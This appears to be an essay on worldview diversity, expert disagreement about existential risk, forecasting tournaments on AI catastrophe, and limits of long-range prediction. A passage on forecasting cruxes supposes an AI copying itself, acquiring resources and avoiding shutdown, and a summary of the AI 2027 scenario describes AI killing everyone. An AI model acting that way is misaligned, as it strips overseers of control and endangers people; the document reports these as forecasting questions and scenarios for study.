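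Lu Hong and Scott Page made the boldest claim for diversity in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They simulated agents searching for the highest value on a large ring of numbers. Each agent followed its own fixed rule for how far ahead to look, and when one got stuck, another took over. Groups of randomly chosen agents did better than groups of the best individual performers, because the best performers tended to use similar rules and get stuck in the same places. Hong and Page also proved that, under certain conditions, a random group will almost surely do better.

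The mathematician Abigail Thompson attacked this work in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). The theorem assumes that whenever an agent gets stuck short of the best answer, some other agent can improve on that agent's answer. A big enough random group will contain every kind of agent, so it finds the best answer. The group of top performers, chosen from a vast pool, consists of copies of a single agent, which can't help each other. Thompson concluded that the mathematics proved almost nothing about real groups.

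Her criticism of the theorem seems right to me for real committees, because no government chooses between a crowd with every useful skill and ten copies of the same expert. The simulation shows that a tenth expert with the same training may add less than a weaker one who would look for solutions elsewhere, which is a more modest finding but still useful. The experts may still be the better choice on a problem where ability carries over from one case to the next.

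### Plural worldviews and closed ones

In *A World of Views*, Veitas and Weinbaum (2014) extend the defence of diversity to whole worldviews. They argue that technology is changing the world faster than anyone can model it, and that people who act on unreliable models make society more fragile. Their remedy is a society of many worldviews that are modular and open. A modular worldview is made up of fairly independent sets of ideas, values and methods, so a person can replace one set without rebuilding the rest. People with open worldviews can exchange ideas with those who hold rival ones. People would form temporary coalitions around shared interests, much as programmers do in open-source projects, instead of relying on fixed hierarchies such as nation states.

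Modularity would have let Lord Kelvin's followers replace their estimate of the Earth's age without giving up physics. But it offers little protection against the minister's mistake, which was in how two sound modules were connected.

A more serious difficulty is that Veitas and Weinbaum treat cooperation as optional. They expect technology to bring such abundance that nobody will need to compete to survive. But even rich societies share one stratosphere and one global temperature. Suppose that spraying the stratosphere to cool the planet would be harmful, and five governments judge it independently, each with a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it beneficial. If any of them can act alone, the chance that at least one will spray is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. "The Unilateralist's Curse", a 2016 paper by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, is named after this problem. The more independent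 judges there are, the more likely it is that the most mistaken one will decide for everybody. If the five had to decide by majority, the chance of the same mistake would be under 1%.

The opposite danger is a single worldview that nobody may question. Aerts and colleagues warn that striving for one worldview can lead to totalitarianism. They want many worldviews with coherent connections between them, so their position is much closer to Veitas and Weinbaum's than their complaints about fragmentation suggest.

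An ideological fanatic is certain of her doctrine, divides people into the righteous and the wicked, and will use almost any means against the wicked. Her worldview may be very well integrated, with an answer to every question and objection. But if her credence in the doctrine is exactly 1, then by the rules of probability no observation can lower it. She therefore gains nothing from evidence, or from waiting for more of it, on any question the doctrine settles. If she controls a powerful technology, she also has a reason to make her decisions hard to reverse, since she expects later doubters to be wrong.

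China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, shows how enforced agreement can make a country's knowledge more fragmented. Officials made farmers plant seedlings far too close together, partly because of the theories of the Soviet agronomist Trofim Lysenko, whose critics had lost their posts and sometimes their lives. Local leaders who feared punishment reported enormous harvests, and the state took grain based on those reports. Tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed. Amartya Sen writes in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that at the famine's height the authorities believed they had 100 million tonnes more grain than they did. The official reports looked consistent, but villagers knew that the fields had failed and couldn't safely tell the people who set the quotas.

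### Separate estimates and joint decisions

The agency with two offices can avoid the certain loss without making them agree. The offices keep estimating the chance of an accident separately, so that neither copies the other's mistakes, but the agency trades only on the average of their figures, which is 6%. A £100 claim is then worth £6 to the agency, so it refuses to sell one for £3 or buy one for £9. If one office has a better record, the agency can give its figure more weight.

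This works because the offices disagree about a number and share a budget. Separate action does less harm when its effects are local and reversible. Two cities that try different traffic rules may both learn something, and neither has to live with the other's mistake. Governments that disagree about intervening in the stratosphere can't experiment separately in this way, because the effects would not stay within one country.

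Averaging also can't settle a disagreement about values. If one office cares only about people alive today and the other gives equal weight to people in a thousand years, the midpoint between their valuations may reflect a view that neither finds defensible. Averaging wouldn't help the minister either, since she didn't disagree with anyone, and keeping her two files apart had no benefit to offset the danger.

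## Expert disagreement about existential risk as a test

The two offices that put the chance of an accident at 2% and 10% never compared their evidence. If they had, their estimates might have been closer. The economist Robert Aumann proved a strong version of this in 1976. Suppose two perfectly rational people start with the same credences and then learn different things. If each knows the other's present credence, knows that the other knows hers, and so on, they can't disagree. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg point out in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that assuming identical starting credences is problematic. People's starting credences come largely from their worldviews. So when informed people share their evidence and still disagree, different worldviews are one likely reason, though someone may also be reasoning badly or withholding evidence.

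People with different starting credences may even move apart when they learn the same thing. Let C be a catastrophe and *e* a piece of evidence. The rules of probability give

$$\frac{P(C\mid e)}{P(\neg C\mid e)}=\frac{P(e\mid C)}{P(e\mid \neg C)}\times\frac{P(C)}{P(\neg C)}$$

Suppose that one person puts the probability of a catastrophe at 0.12% and another puts it at 20%. Both then see new evidence, which they agree is ten times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not. The first person should raise their estimate to 1.2% and the second to 71%. The gap between them grows from 20 percentage points to 70, although neither has made a mistake. To raise the first person's estimate to 20%, the evidence would have to be about 208 times as likely if the catastrophe is coming.

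Lasting disagreement is therefore weak evidence of bad reasoning. It is more suspicious if people hardly change their views after hearing many new arguments.

### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The rest were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. Everyone first made forecasts alone, then worked in a team of only experts or only superforecasters, then in a mixed team, and finally read another team's reasoning.

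Paying people for accuracy is difficult when the question is whether humanity will be extinct by 2100. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) describes ordinary forecasting tournaments as badly suited to the subject, because feedback comes too slowly and nobody is sure which early signs matter. For the long-run questions, the institute therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), forecasters rewarded this way were as accurate on questions with checkable answers as those rewarded for being right. But that doesn't show that the method works for 2100, because if everyone shares a mistake, a forecaster can earn a perfect score by predicting it. The tournament also offered money for persuading others.

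The institute published the median forecasts in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) and in a later report. A catastrophe here means an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The AI figures in the experts' column come from the AI experts.

| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
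| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. The two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. People who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. Understanding these risks takes largely different technical knowledge, so part of the disagreement probably came from differing general views of how fragile the world is.

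Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find the result puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence by the rules of probability. They find it less puzzling if the participants were looking to confirm what they already believed and had little fear of an embarrassing score on questions about the distant future. They note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were.

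That fits their explanation, but it could also be because the participants heard few arguments that were new to them. An AI researcher who has argued about extinction for ten years has already allowed for the usual objections, and hearing them again shouldn't change her view. Several participants also complained about the format in comments on the institute's announcement. One had wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements in depth, because he doubted that written comment threads were enough. Another said that replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning.

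The figures may be less reliable than they look. When the institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds ("1 in 1,000") put the risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. The two versions of the survey may have differed in their examples as well as their format, and the tournament's participants were more used to probabilities than the public. Still, an institute employee wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team. If a change of wording could move an expert's figure even tenfold, we couldn't conclude much from a gap between 3% and 0.38%.

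### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute published the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters more badly. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

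| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Each of these four results favours the experts' picture of AI progress over the superforecasters' by a factor of between two and four. Multiplied together, the factors come to about 65, which would be strong evidence if the results were independent. They aren't, because a single burst of progress in language models produced all four, so the true factor is probably much smaller. It also applies only to how fast AI improves, and someone could expect very rapid progress and still think extinction nearly impossible.

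Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

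Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters couldn't beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly, and simple rules are hard to beat on such questions. The median of everyone's forecasts was far more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, as one would expect when people make different errors that partly cancel out.

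The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would indicate whose long-run forecasts to trust, but so far it hasn't. People who scored well on the 38 questions were no more or less worried about existential risk than people who scored badly. This may be because predicting a benchmark score and predicting extinction are different skills. Or people with very different views of the century may expect much the same of its first few years, in which case near-term questions can't separate them.

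### A search for questions that would change minds

One objection to the tournament was that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggested this in *The Extinction Tournament*. In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and more time. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the result in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). They recruited eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, and eleven "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks each person had a video call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's beliefs.

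Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six people in the concerned group lowered their estimates. Three of them gave the political response to AI that spring as their reason, but only one mentioned something like an argument about history, which was a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared.

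Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. At the end, each side listed the best arguments of the other, and the lists largely matched what the other side had written for itself. Both knew that the sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard, for example, and that the concerned group thought nobody knew how to make a powerful AI reliably pursue its intended aims. (Some participants did still feel misunderstood.)

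The more original part of the project was a search for "cruxes", questions with an answer by 2030 that would change people's minds about 2100. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas, and the researchers turned the best into forecasting questions. A good crux needs a reasonable chance of going either way as well as a large effect on belief. The researchers' example of a fairly good one is a question to which a concerned participant gives a 20% chance of "yes". Her forecast of catastrophe would fall to 6.2% after a yes and rise to 29.7% after a no. On average that gives

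$$0.2\times 6.2\%+0.8\times 29.7\%=25\%,$$

which is her present forecast, as it should be. By the researchers' measure, an answer like this is only 5–10% as informative as learning for certain whether the catastrophe happens. About half of the participants in each group had a question that good.

One of the best cruxes for bringing the sides together was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance by 2030, and the median sceptic gave it 1%. If it happened, the median sceptic's forecast of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%. Yet learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

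Several things could explain such a small effect. Seven years may be too short to learn much about the following seventy. Sceptics also can't consistently think they are likely to become much more worried. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't also see more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or more, since that alone would push her present figure above 0.1%. The researchers may have missed better questions. And the two sides might interpret the same answer differently. If an AI is reported to have resisted being switched off, a concerned participant may imagine it defying a government, while a sceptic imagines a laboratory result that only technically satisfies the question's wording.

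Disagreement about economic growth could have widened the gap between the groups. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the median sceptic gave 2%. Every sceptic gave a lower chance than every concerned participant. But ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no effect. Some would take it as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was near.

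Both groups also said they would change their minds if certain other people did. The median sceptic's estimate would move to 1% if superforecasters as a group became more worried, and to 0.02% if they didn't. Rosenberg and colleagues think that people mostly take it as a sign of new evidence when those they trust change their minds. Using other people's judgement this way is sensible, but a group whose members all wait for each other may be slow to react.

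### What the two sides still disagreed about

The two sides agreed about more than their headline forecasts suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The two sides also gave similar chances that AI would do severe harm within a thousand years, if "severe harm" includes extinction, halving the population or making most lives very bad.

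| Chance of severe harm from AI (medians) | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time before 3023 | 30% | 40% |

Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans in 2045 as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that only people could do, slow progress in robotics, and delays in adopting new systems.

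Rosenberg and colleagues trace the rest of the disagreement to more general beliefs. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps, whereas the sceptics wanted a demonstration.

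This last difference may affect what people mean by a probability. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die that you know has a star on one side and might have one on three others. You could reasonably answer 1/6 if asked how confident you are that a star will come up, and 4/6 if asked whether one could. The answers differ because of the three sides you are unsure about. Similarly, a sceptic who counts only demonstrated dangers and a concerned researcher who counts everything that nobody has ruled out may be answering different questions about the same risk. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 0.12% and 20%, but part of the gap may not be disagreement about the facts.

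The evidence that worldviews cause the disagreement is suggestive at best. It comes mostly from the reasons participants gave, and nobody can randomly assign people a different worldview to see whether their forecasts change. The researchers also chose the 22 participants because they disagreed strongly, so the project can't show how common such deep disagreements are. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much of the gap comes from explicit arguments, from worldviews that are hard to put into words, or from motives unrelated to truth.

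It is also not unusual for opponents to finish a joint project with their beliefs unchanged. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of the scientists surveyed said that working with a rival had led to a change of belief, while 24% said it hadn't and 41% said the matter was complicated. Those scientists could run experiments together, but disagreements about the year 2100 can't be tested that way.

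In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a much larger panel of 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, with surveys roughly every month. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) asked about artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that outperforms a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. If this arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The superforecasters of 2022 had expected slower AI progress than the experts did, but the panels and the question were different, so this isn't clear evidence that the two groups' views have converged. The two groups of 2023 had also already shown that forecasters can agree about dates and still disagree about danger.

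### Two pictures of AI from 2025

Two texts published in April 2025 set out the rival worldviews in detail. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the world, but over decades, because even when a laboratory invents a method quickly, somebody has to turn it into a useful product, and hospitals, courts and firms have to reorganise their work around it. They think people are right to adopt it slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They also distinguish intelligence from power, and think people can stay in control of very capable systems by limiting what the systems may do and checking how they behave.

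*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, is a scenario told almost month by month. In early 2027 a fictional American company automates programming. It then uses its AI for AI research, each generation helps build the next, and by about the end of the year the company has superintelligence, with China close behind. In one ending the company keeps racing and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the other it slows down to build systems that people can understand, and a small group ends up with enormous power.

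The two sides disagree mainly about where the slowest step lies. Narayanan and Kapoor place it outside the laboratory. In *AI 2027* the decisive events happen inside the AI company and don't depend on hospitals reorganising. Slow adoption by hospitals is therefore weak evidence against *AI 2027*, and an excellent benchmark score is weak evidence against *AI as Normal Technology*, so each side can follow the same news for years and feel confirmed.

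The two worldviews lead to different policies. Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, such as better defences against misuse and institutions that can absorb shocks. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few licensed companies, because this would concentrate power and create a single point of failure. Someone with the other worldview may see keeping the most capable systems in few hands as a precaution, and resilience as little use against an adversary that outthinks everyone. The scenario contained no policy recommendation, but Lifland has since called for a pause.

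In November 2025 members of both camps published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in the magazine Asterisk. They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until it can do nearly everything people do, but would stop being normal if systems that capable arrived and spread soon. They expected AI to master most existing benchmarks but still fail at some mundane tasks. They accepted that nobody has solved the problem of giving AI the right aims, that AI shouldn't yet control critical systems, and that a secret, self-accelerating research programme would be bad. They also backed transparency, outside audits and governments that understand the industry. They agreed on these points without settling when AI would be able to do nearly everything people do.

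The evidence from 2026 has tested the two views unevenly. Another of the institute's reports, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), takes recent benchmark results as a sign that the median expert substantially underestimates progress. This supports those who expected fast progress, as Kokotajlo and colleagues did, but both camps had expected AI to master the benchmarks. The more telling claim in *AI 2027* is that automating AI research will speed up further AI research. In his December 2026 reply to Amodei, Lifland still treated full automation of AI research as something a waiting period could delay, so it had not happened yet. The scenario places it in 2027.

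Narayanan and Kapoor's central claim will take much longer to test, because it concerns decades of adoption. The July statement by employees of AI companies somewhat challenges their view, because it concerns automated research, while the constraints that Narayanan and Kapoor describe mainly slow the use of AI outside the laboratory. But the signatories were making a prediction, and their worry doesn't show that it will come true.

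### When the gap changes a decision

None of these projects asked anyone to make a decision, so they can't show directly whether disagreement makes decisions worse. But their estimates allow a rough calculation of when it would matter. If an existential catastrophe means the death of 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths is about 10 million at the sceptics' 0.12% and 1.6 billion at the concerned group's 20%. A safety measure that removed a tenth of the risk would save about 1 million lives on the first estimate and 160 million on the second.

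Both sides should support the measure even if it did as much harm as 100,000 deaths. One sceptic made nearly the same point, writing that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policy as a 25% chance, since both are far too high. The tournament's surveys also support this. When asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks, experts and superforecasters both gave AI the largest share.

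But if the measure did as much harm as 10 million deaths, as a long halt to useful research conceivably could, the sceptics should reject it and the concerned group should accept it. A government then has to judge who is right, or at least combine the estimates. Averaging worked well for the agency with two offices, but here the result depends on how one averages. The midpoint of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%, which implies that the measure saves 80 million expected lives. The geometric mean of the odds, another common method, gives 1.7%, or about 14 million lives. If the measure did as much harm as 50 million deaths, a government using the midpoint would accept it and one using the geometric mean would reject it.

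### Whether the whole field shares one worldview

The sceptics and the concerned group might also share assumptions that neither has examined. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the study of existential risk. It combines strong longtermism with transhumanism (the hope that technology will carry people beyond their biological limits) and total utilitarianism (the view that a future is better the more total well-being it contains).

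Cremer and Kemp mainly object that this approach is built into the basic definitions. If an existential catastrophe includes any permanent failure to reach humanity's full technological potential, a peaceful world that gave up advanced technology for good would count as one, though many people wouldn't call it a catastrophe. They want researchers to separate the factual question of what could kill everyone from the ethical question of which futures are worth having. They also want a more varied group of researchers and more democratic control, since a small, unrepresentative community could otherwise recommend dangerous or oppressive measures in the name of all humanity.

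The tournament gives some support to their worry about who counts as an expert. About 42% of its experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about existential risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. For the 2023 project, the researchers found the concerned participants through that community and through staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. This was reasonable for a study that needed people able to argue one side well, but it would be a mistake to treat the concerned participants' median of 20% as the opinion of AI experts in general.

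One reply is that nobody needs a techno-utopian worldview to fear extinction, because extinction would kill everyone now alive. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) also appeals to duties to past generations and to humanity's possible significance in the universe. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023) that governments' ordinary cost-benefit rules already justify spending much more on prevention. These arguments answer the objection for many cheap precautions, but less well for claims that depend on how much future lives count, such as the claim that extinction would be vastly worse than a disaster that killed 99% of people.

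Another reply is that a shared background doesn't make a conclusion false. The superforecasters mostly came from outside the movement and still gave extinction a 1% chance this century, which is not a complacent estimate. But they were only partly independent, because they answered questions the institute had written and read background material it had supplied.

Involving the public would improve forecasts only if the public's errors were different from those of existing forecasters and not much larger. On the tournament's near-term questions, the public did far worse than either group of specialists. This is a reason to be wary of asking the public for probabilities, but a much weaker reason to exclude them from discussing how much risk to accept for a given benefit, or whether a future without advanced technology would be a tragedy. Future people can't take part in either discussion.

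## How far outcomes and choices can be predicted

Everyone in these forecasting projects assumed that present evidence can support one forecast for 2100 over another. The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known reason to doubt that. He was attacking historicism, his term for the view that the social sciences exist mainly to predict history and can do so by finding its underlying laws or trends. Marx's prediction that capitalism must give way to socialism is the standard example.

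### Popper's argument

Popper (1972), in *La miseria del historicismo*, the Spanish edition of *The Poverty of Historicism*, gives the argument in a preface that dates from 1957:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

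He infers that there can be no theoretical history to match theoretical physics, and that historicism therefore collapses.

Almost everyone would agree that knowledge changes history. In *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, McDonough (2021) gives the example of antibiotics, whose enormous effects nobody could have foreseen.

Popper claimed that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. His main argument is that if knowledge grows, people can't anticipate today what they will learn only tomorrow, because anyone who could state the discovery would already have made it. He also claimed to have a formal proof that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a machine, can work out its own future results in advance, because it would finish the prediction only after the results had arrived.

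This argument is convincing about the content of a discovery, but people can know a good deal about a discovery without knowing its content. A doctor who sends off a blood sample on Monday knows that she will learn by Friday whether the patient has the disease, and she can plan for both answers. The timing of research results is harder to predict, but the growth of knowledge depends partly on things that anyone can study, such as how many people work on a problem and who pays them.

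The conclusion is also stronger than the premises allow. An unpredictable influence on history doesn't make every feature of history unpredictable. For example, the number of 60-year-olds in the world in 2066 can't be higher than the number of 20-year-olds in 2026, whatever anyone discovers in between. A cure for cancer would only bring the number closer to that limit.

Popper more or less accepts this. He says his argument rules out predicting events only to the extent that new knowledge might affect them, and that economists, for instance, can still predict what will happen under certain conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes how he distinguished such conditional predictions from prophecies. An astronomer who foretells an eclipse combines a conditional prediction (if the Moon is here now, it will be there in June) with the observation that the Moon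 is here. Over long periods this works only for systems that are isolated, stable and repetitive, like the solar system but unlike human society. Popper also warned against treating trends as laws, because a trend can reverse when the conditions behind it change. Malthus expected population growth to cause mass starvation, and on McDonough's account he was wrong because he couldn't know how farming would improve.

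Much of what an official needs to know about stratospheric spraying is conditional. Popper allowed conditional predictions like "If the spraying masks a lot of warming and then stops, temperatures will rise fast", but not prophecies like "the spraying will stop in 2070". But she also needs to estimate how likely a sudden stop is, because the likelier it is, the more the danger matters to her decision. Popper's argument doesn't show that all such estimates are equally good. We can tell without knowing any future science that a programme that depends on one country's annual budget is more likely to stop than one with ten independent funders.

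### Destinations and routes

Bostrom treats predictability as a matter of degree, so even ruling out a single scenario counts as some ability to predict. He adds that predictability needn't fall as people look further ahead. It may be very hard to predict where a traveller will be one hour into her journey, even if it is quite clear that she will have arrived after five. Similarly, if a spraying programme stopped, the climate's eventual return to its unsprayed state would be easier to predict than the first year's temperature, which a volcanic eruption could change.

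The traveller is predictable because she has a destination, which keeps errors in the prediction from accumulating. Suppose a quantity moves up or down by one unit at random each year. It will typically be about two units from its starting point after four years and about ten after a hundred. But if something also pulls the quantity halfway back to a fixed value every year, it will typically stay within about 1.2 units of that value, even after a thousand years. The distant future of technology is easier to predict if technology is similarly pulled toward particular outcomes.

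### Capabilities and their uses

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is that, unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. On this view, research funding may change the order in which capabilities arrive, but not which ones people eventually obtain. Even a neglected capability will arrive, either by an indirect route or because better instruments and theories make it so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

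*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that in the long run nobody could stop the harmful ones without stopping technology altogether. He thought military secrecy worked for perhaps five years. Clancy replies that a few years could now be quite valuable if powerful AI is near.

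The conjecture could be false because some physically possible technology is too difficult for people ever to build. It could also be false because people never build something important that they could build, perhaps because every society able to build it forbids it. Someone can accept the conjecture and still doubt that research will continue.

If the conjecture is true and research does continue, anyone who knows which capabilities are possible knows which ones people will eventually have. Physics sometimes settles what is possible long before engineers can build it. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation for the speed that a rocket can gain:

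$$\Delta v = v_e \ln\frac{m_0}{m_1}$$

Here *vₑ* is the speed of the exhaust, *m₀* is the mass of the rocket with its fuel and *m₁* is its mass without fuel. Sixty-six years before anyone stood on the Moon, Tsiolkovsky could see from this equation that rockets burning liquid fuel might leave the Earth. Eric Drexler calls such work "theoretical applied science". It partly answers Popper, because Tsiolkovsky foresaw that people could learn to do something he didn't yet know how to do.

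But he could not have predicted from the equation that the first people on the Moon would be Americans racing the Soviet Union, or that the landings would stop after three years. People may not use a capability at all, and if they do, how they use it depends, as Bostrom says, on which other technologies arrive first, on laws and culture, on individual choices and on chance.

The conjecture also gives no dates, so a government can't use it to predict whether a weapon will exist in 2040. No observation could refute it while research continues, because a missing capability might still be developed. Nor does it specify the order in which capabilities will be developed, and several steps of the nanotechnology ladder depend on that order.

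Bostrom (2007), in *Technological revolutions*, names three difficulties in judging a technological revolution at its start. Its long-term effects are unpredictable, the role of human choice in bringing it about is unclear, and it may change culture and perhaps human nature as well as material conditions. The third difficulty makes it especially hard to predict how people will use a technology, because that depends on what they want, which the technology may change. For example, people a century into a spraying programme to control the climate might not choose to end it, since they would never have known an unmanaged climate and might think it reckless to leave the temperature to nature.

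### The record of long-range forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of expert forecasts, which he describes in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). From the 1980s until 2003, he collected about 82,000 probability estimates from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics. Most questions had three possible answers: something would increase, decrease or stay about the same. On average, the experts were about as accurate as someone who gave all three answers the same probability. As in the persuasion tournament, simple rules that extended recent trends did better than the experts. Events that the experts had called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time.

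Tetlock also used a questionnaire to sort the experts by how they thought, using labels from an essay by Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" know one big thing and explain as much as they can with it, while "foxes" know many things and expect exceptions. The foxes forecast better. The hedgehogs did worst on long-range questions in their own field, perhaps because they knew enough there to explain away evidence that didn't fit their theory.

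This is some evidence against the hope that a single connected picture of the world leads to better decisions, since a hedgehog's picture is usually the more connected one. But foxes also struggled to beat the statistical rules, so the study doesn't show that they can see far ahead. It may also understate experts' skill. Tetlock left out questions he thought too easy, and the experts easily beat students who had read only short briefings. Hedgehogs also make more extreme forecasts, so occasionally one is spectacularly right, which may matter more than average accuracy to someone worried about a single catastrophe.

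Few of those forecasts looked more than ten years ahead. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change over periods of up to 25 years. Specialists in nuclear proliferation beat generalists, but specialists in borders did not, even in the short run. Accuracy also declined faster for borders as the forecasts looked further ahead.

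Some experts know something useful about the world 25 years ahead, at least on subjects that change slowly, which the researchers chose to give forecasters a fair chance. The result is rather fragile because very few countries acquired nuclear weapons or changed their borders, so a few events can decide who scores well. The researchers found that the proliferation specialists would have had a bigger lead if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, but that a nuclear war would have eliminated that lead.

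The most useful old technology forecast is in Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000* (1967), which lists 100 innovations as very likely to appear before the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Richard Albright had a panel judge the list. The panel judged that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time, though about 80% of those in computing and communications had. "Very likely" events should happen much more than half of the time, so Kahn and Wiener were overconfident outside computing and communications.

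Other old forecasts are harder to score. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser reported that most of those he found were too vague to check and gave no probabilities. A list of predictions also can't show how many important technologies the forecasters failed to imagine.

### Trends and epistemic regimes

Albright put the success in computing down to steady trends, which forecasters could simply extend. But extending a trend can go badly wrong, and Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, give two examples. The historian Henry Adams started from the growth of coal output and predicted in 1909 that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 Theodore Modis fitted an S-shaped curve to the spread of the internet and expected its use to level off at about 72% of the population. In the United States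 it has since passed 90%. (Modis had said that his figure was only notional.)

Adams saw no ceiling and Modis put the ceiling too low. Such mistakes are easy to make because something that grows towards a ceiling looks at first almost exactly like something that will grow for ever. On the usual S-curve, a quantity *x* with a ceiling *K* grows at the rate

$$r\left(1-\frac{x}{K}\right)$$

where *r* is its growth rate when it is very small. At 5% of the ceiling it is still growing at 95% of that rate, and ordinary noise in the data can hide the difference.

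Fisher and Severini think that forecasts of AI depend on three questions that technical knowledge can't settle. Is intelligence possible outside biology, and would anyone recognise it? How much of history should a forecaster extrapolate from? Will innovation accelerate, keep a steady pace or run into bottlenecks? On the last question, they cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so research effort has to double in that time to keep the same pace. They also report that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton attributes the split between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and attributes his own worry to being "mildly depressed".

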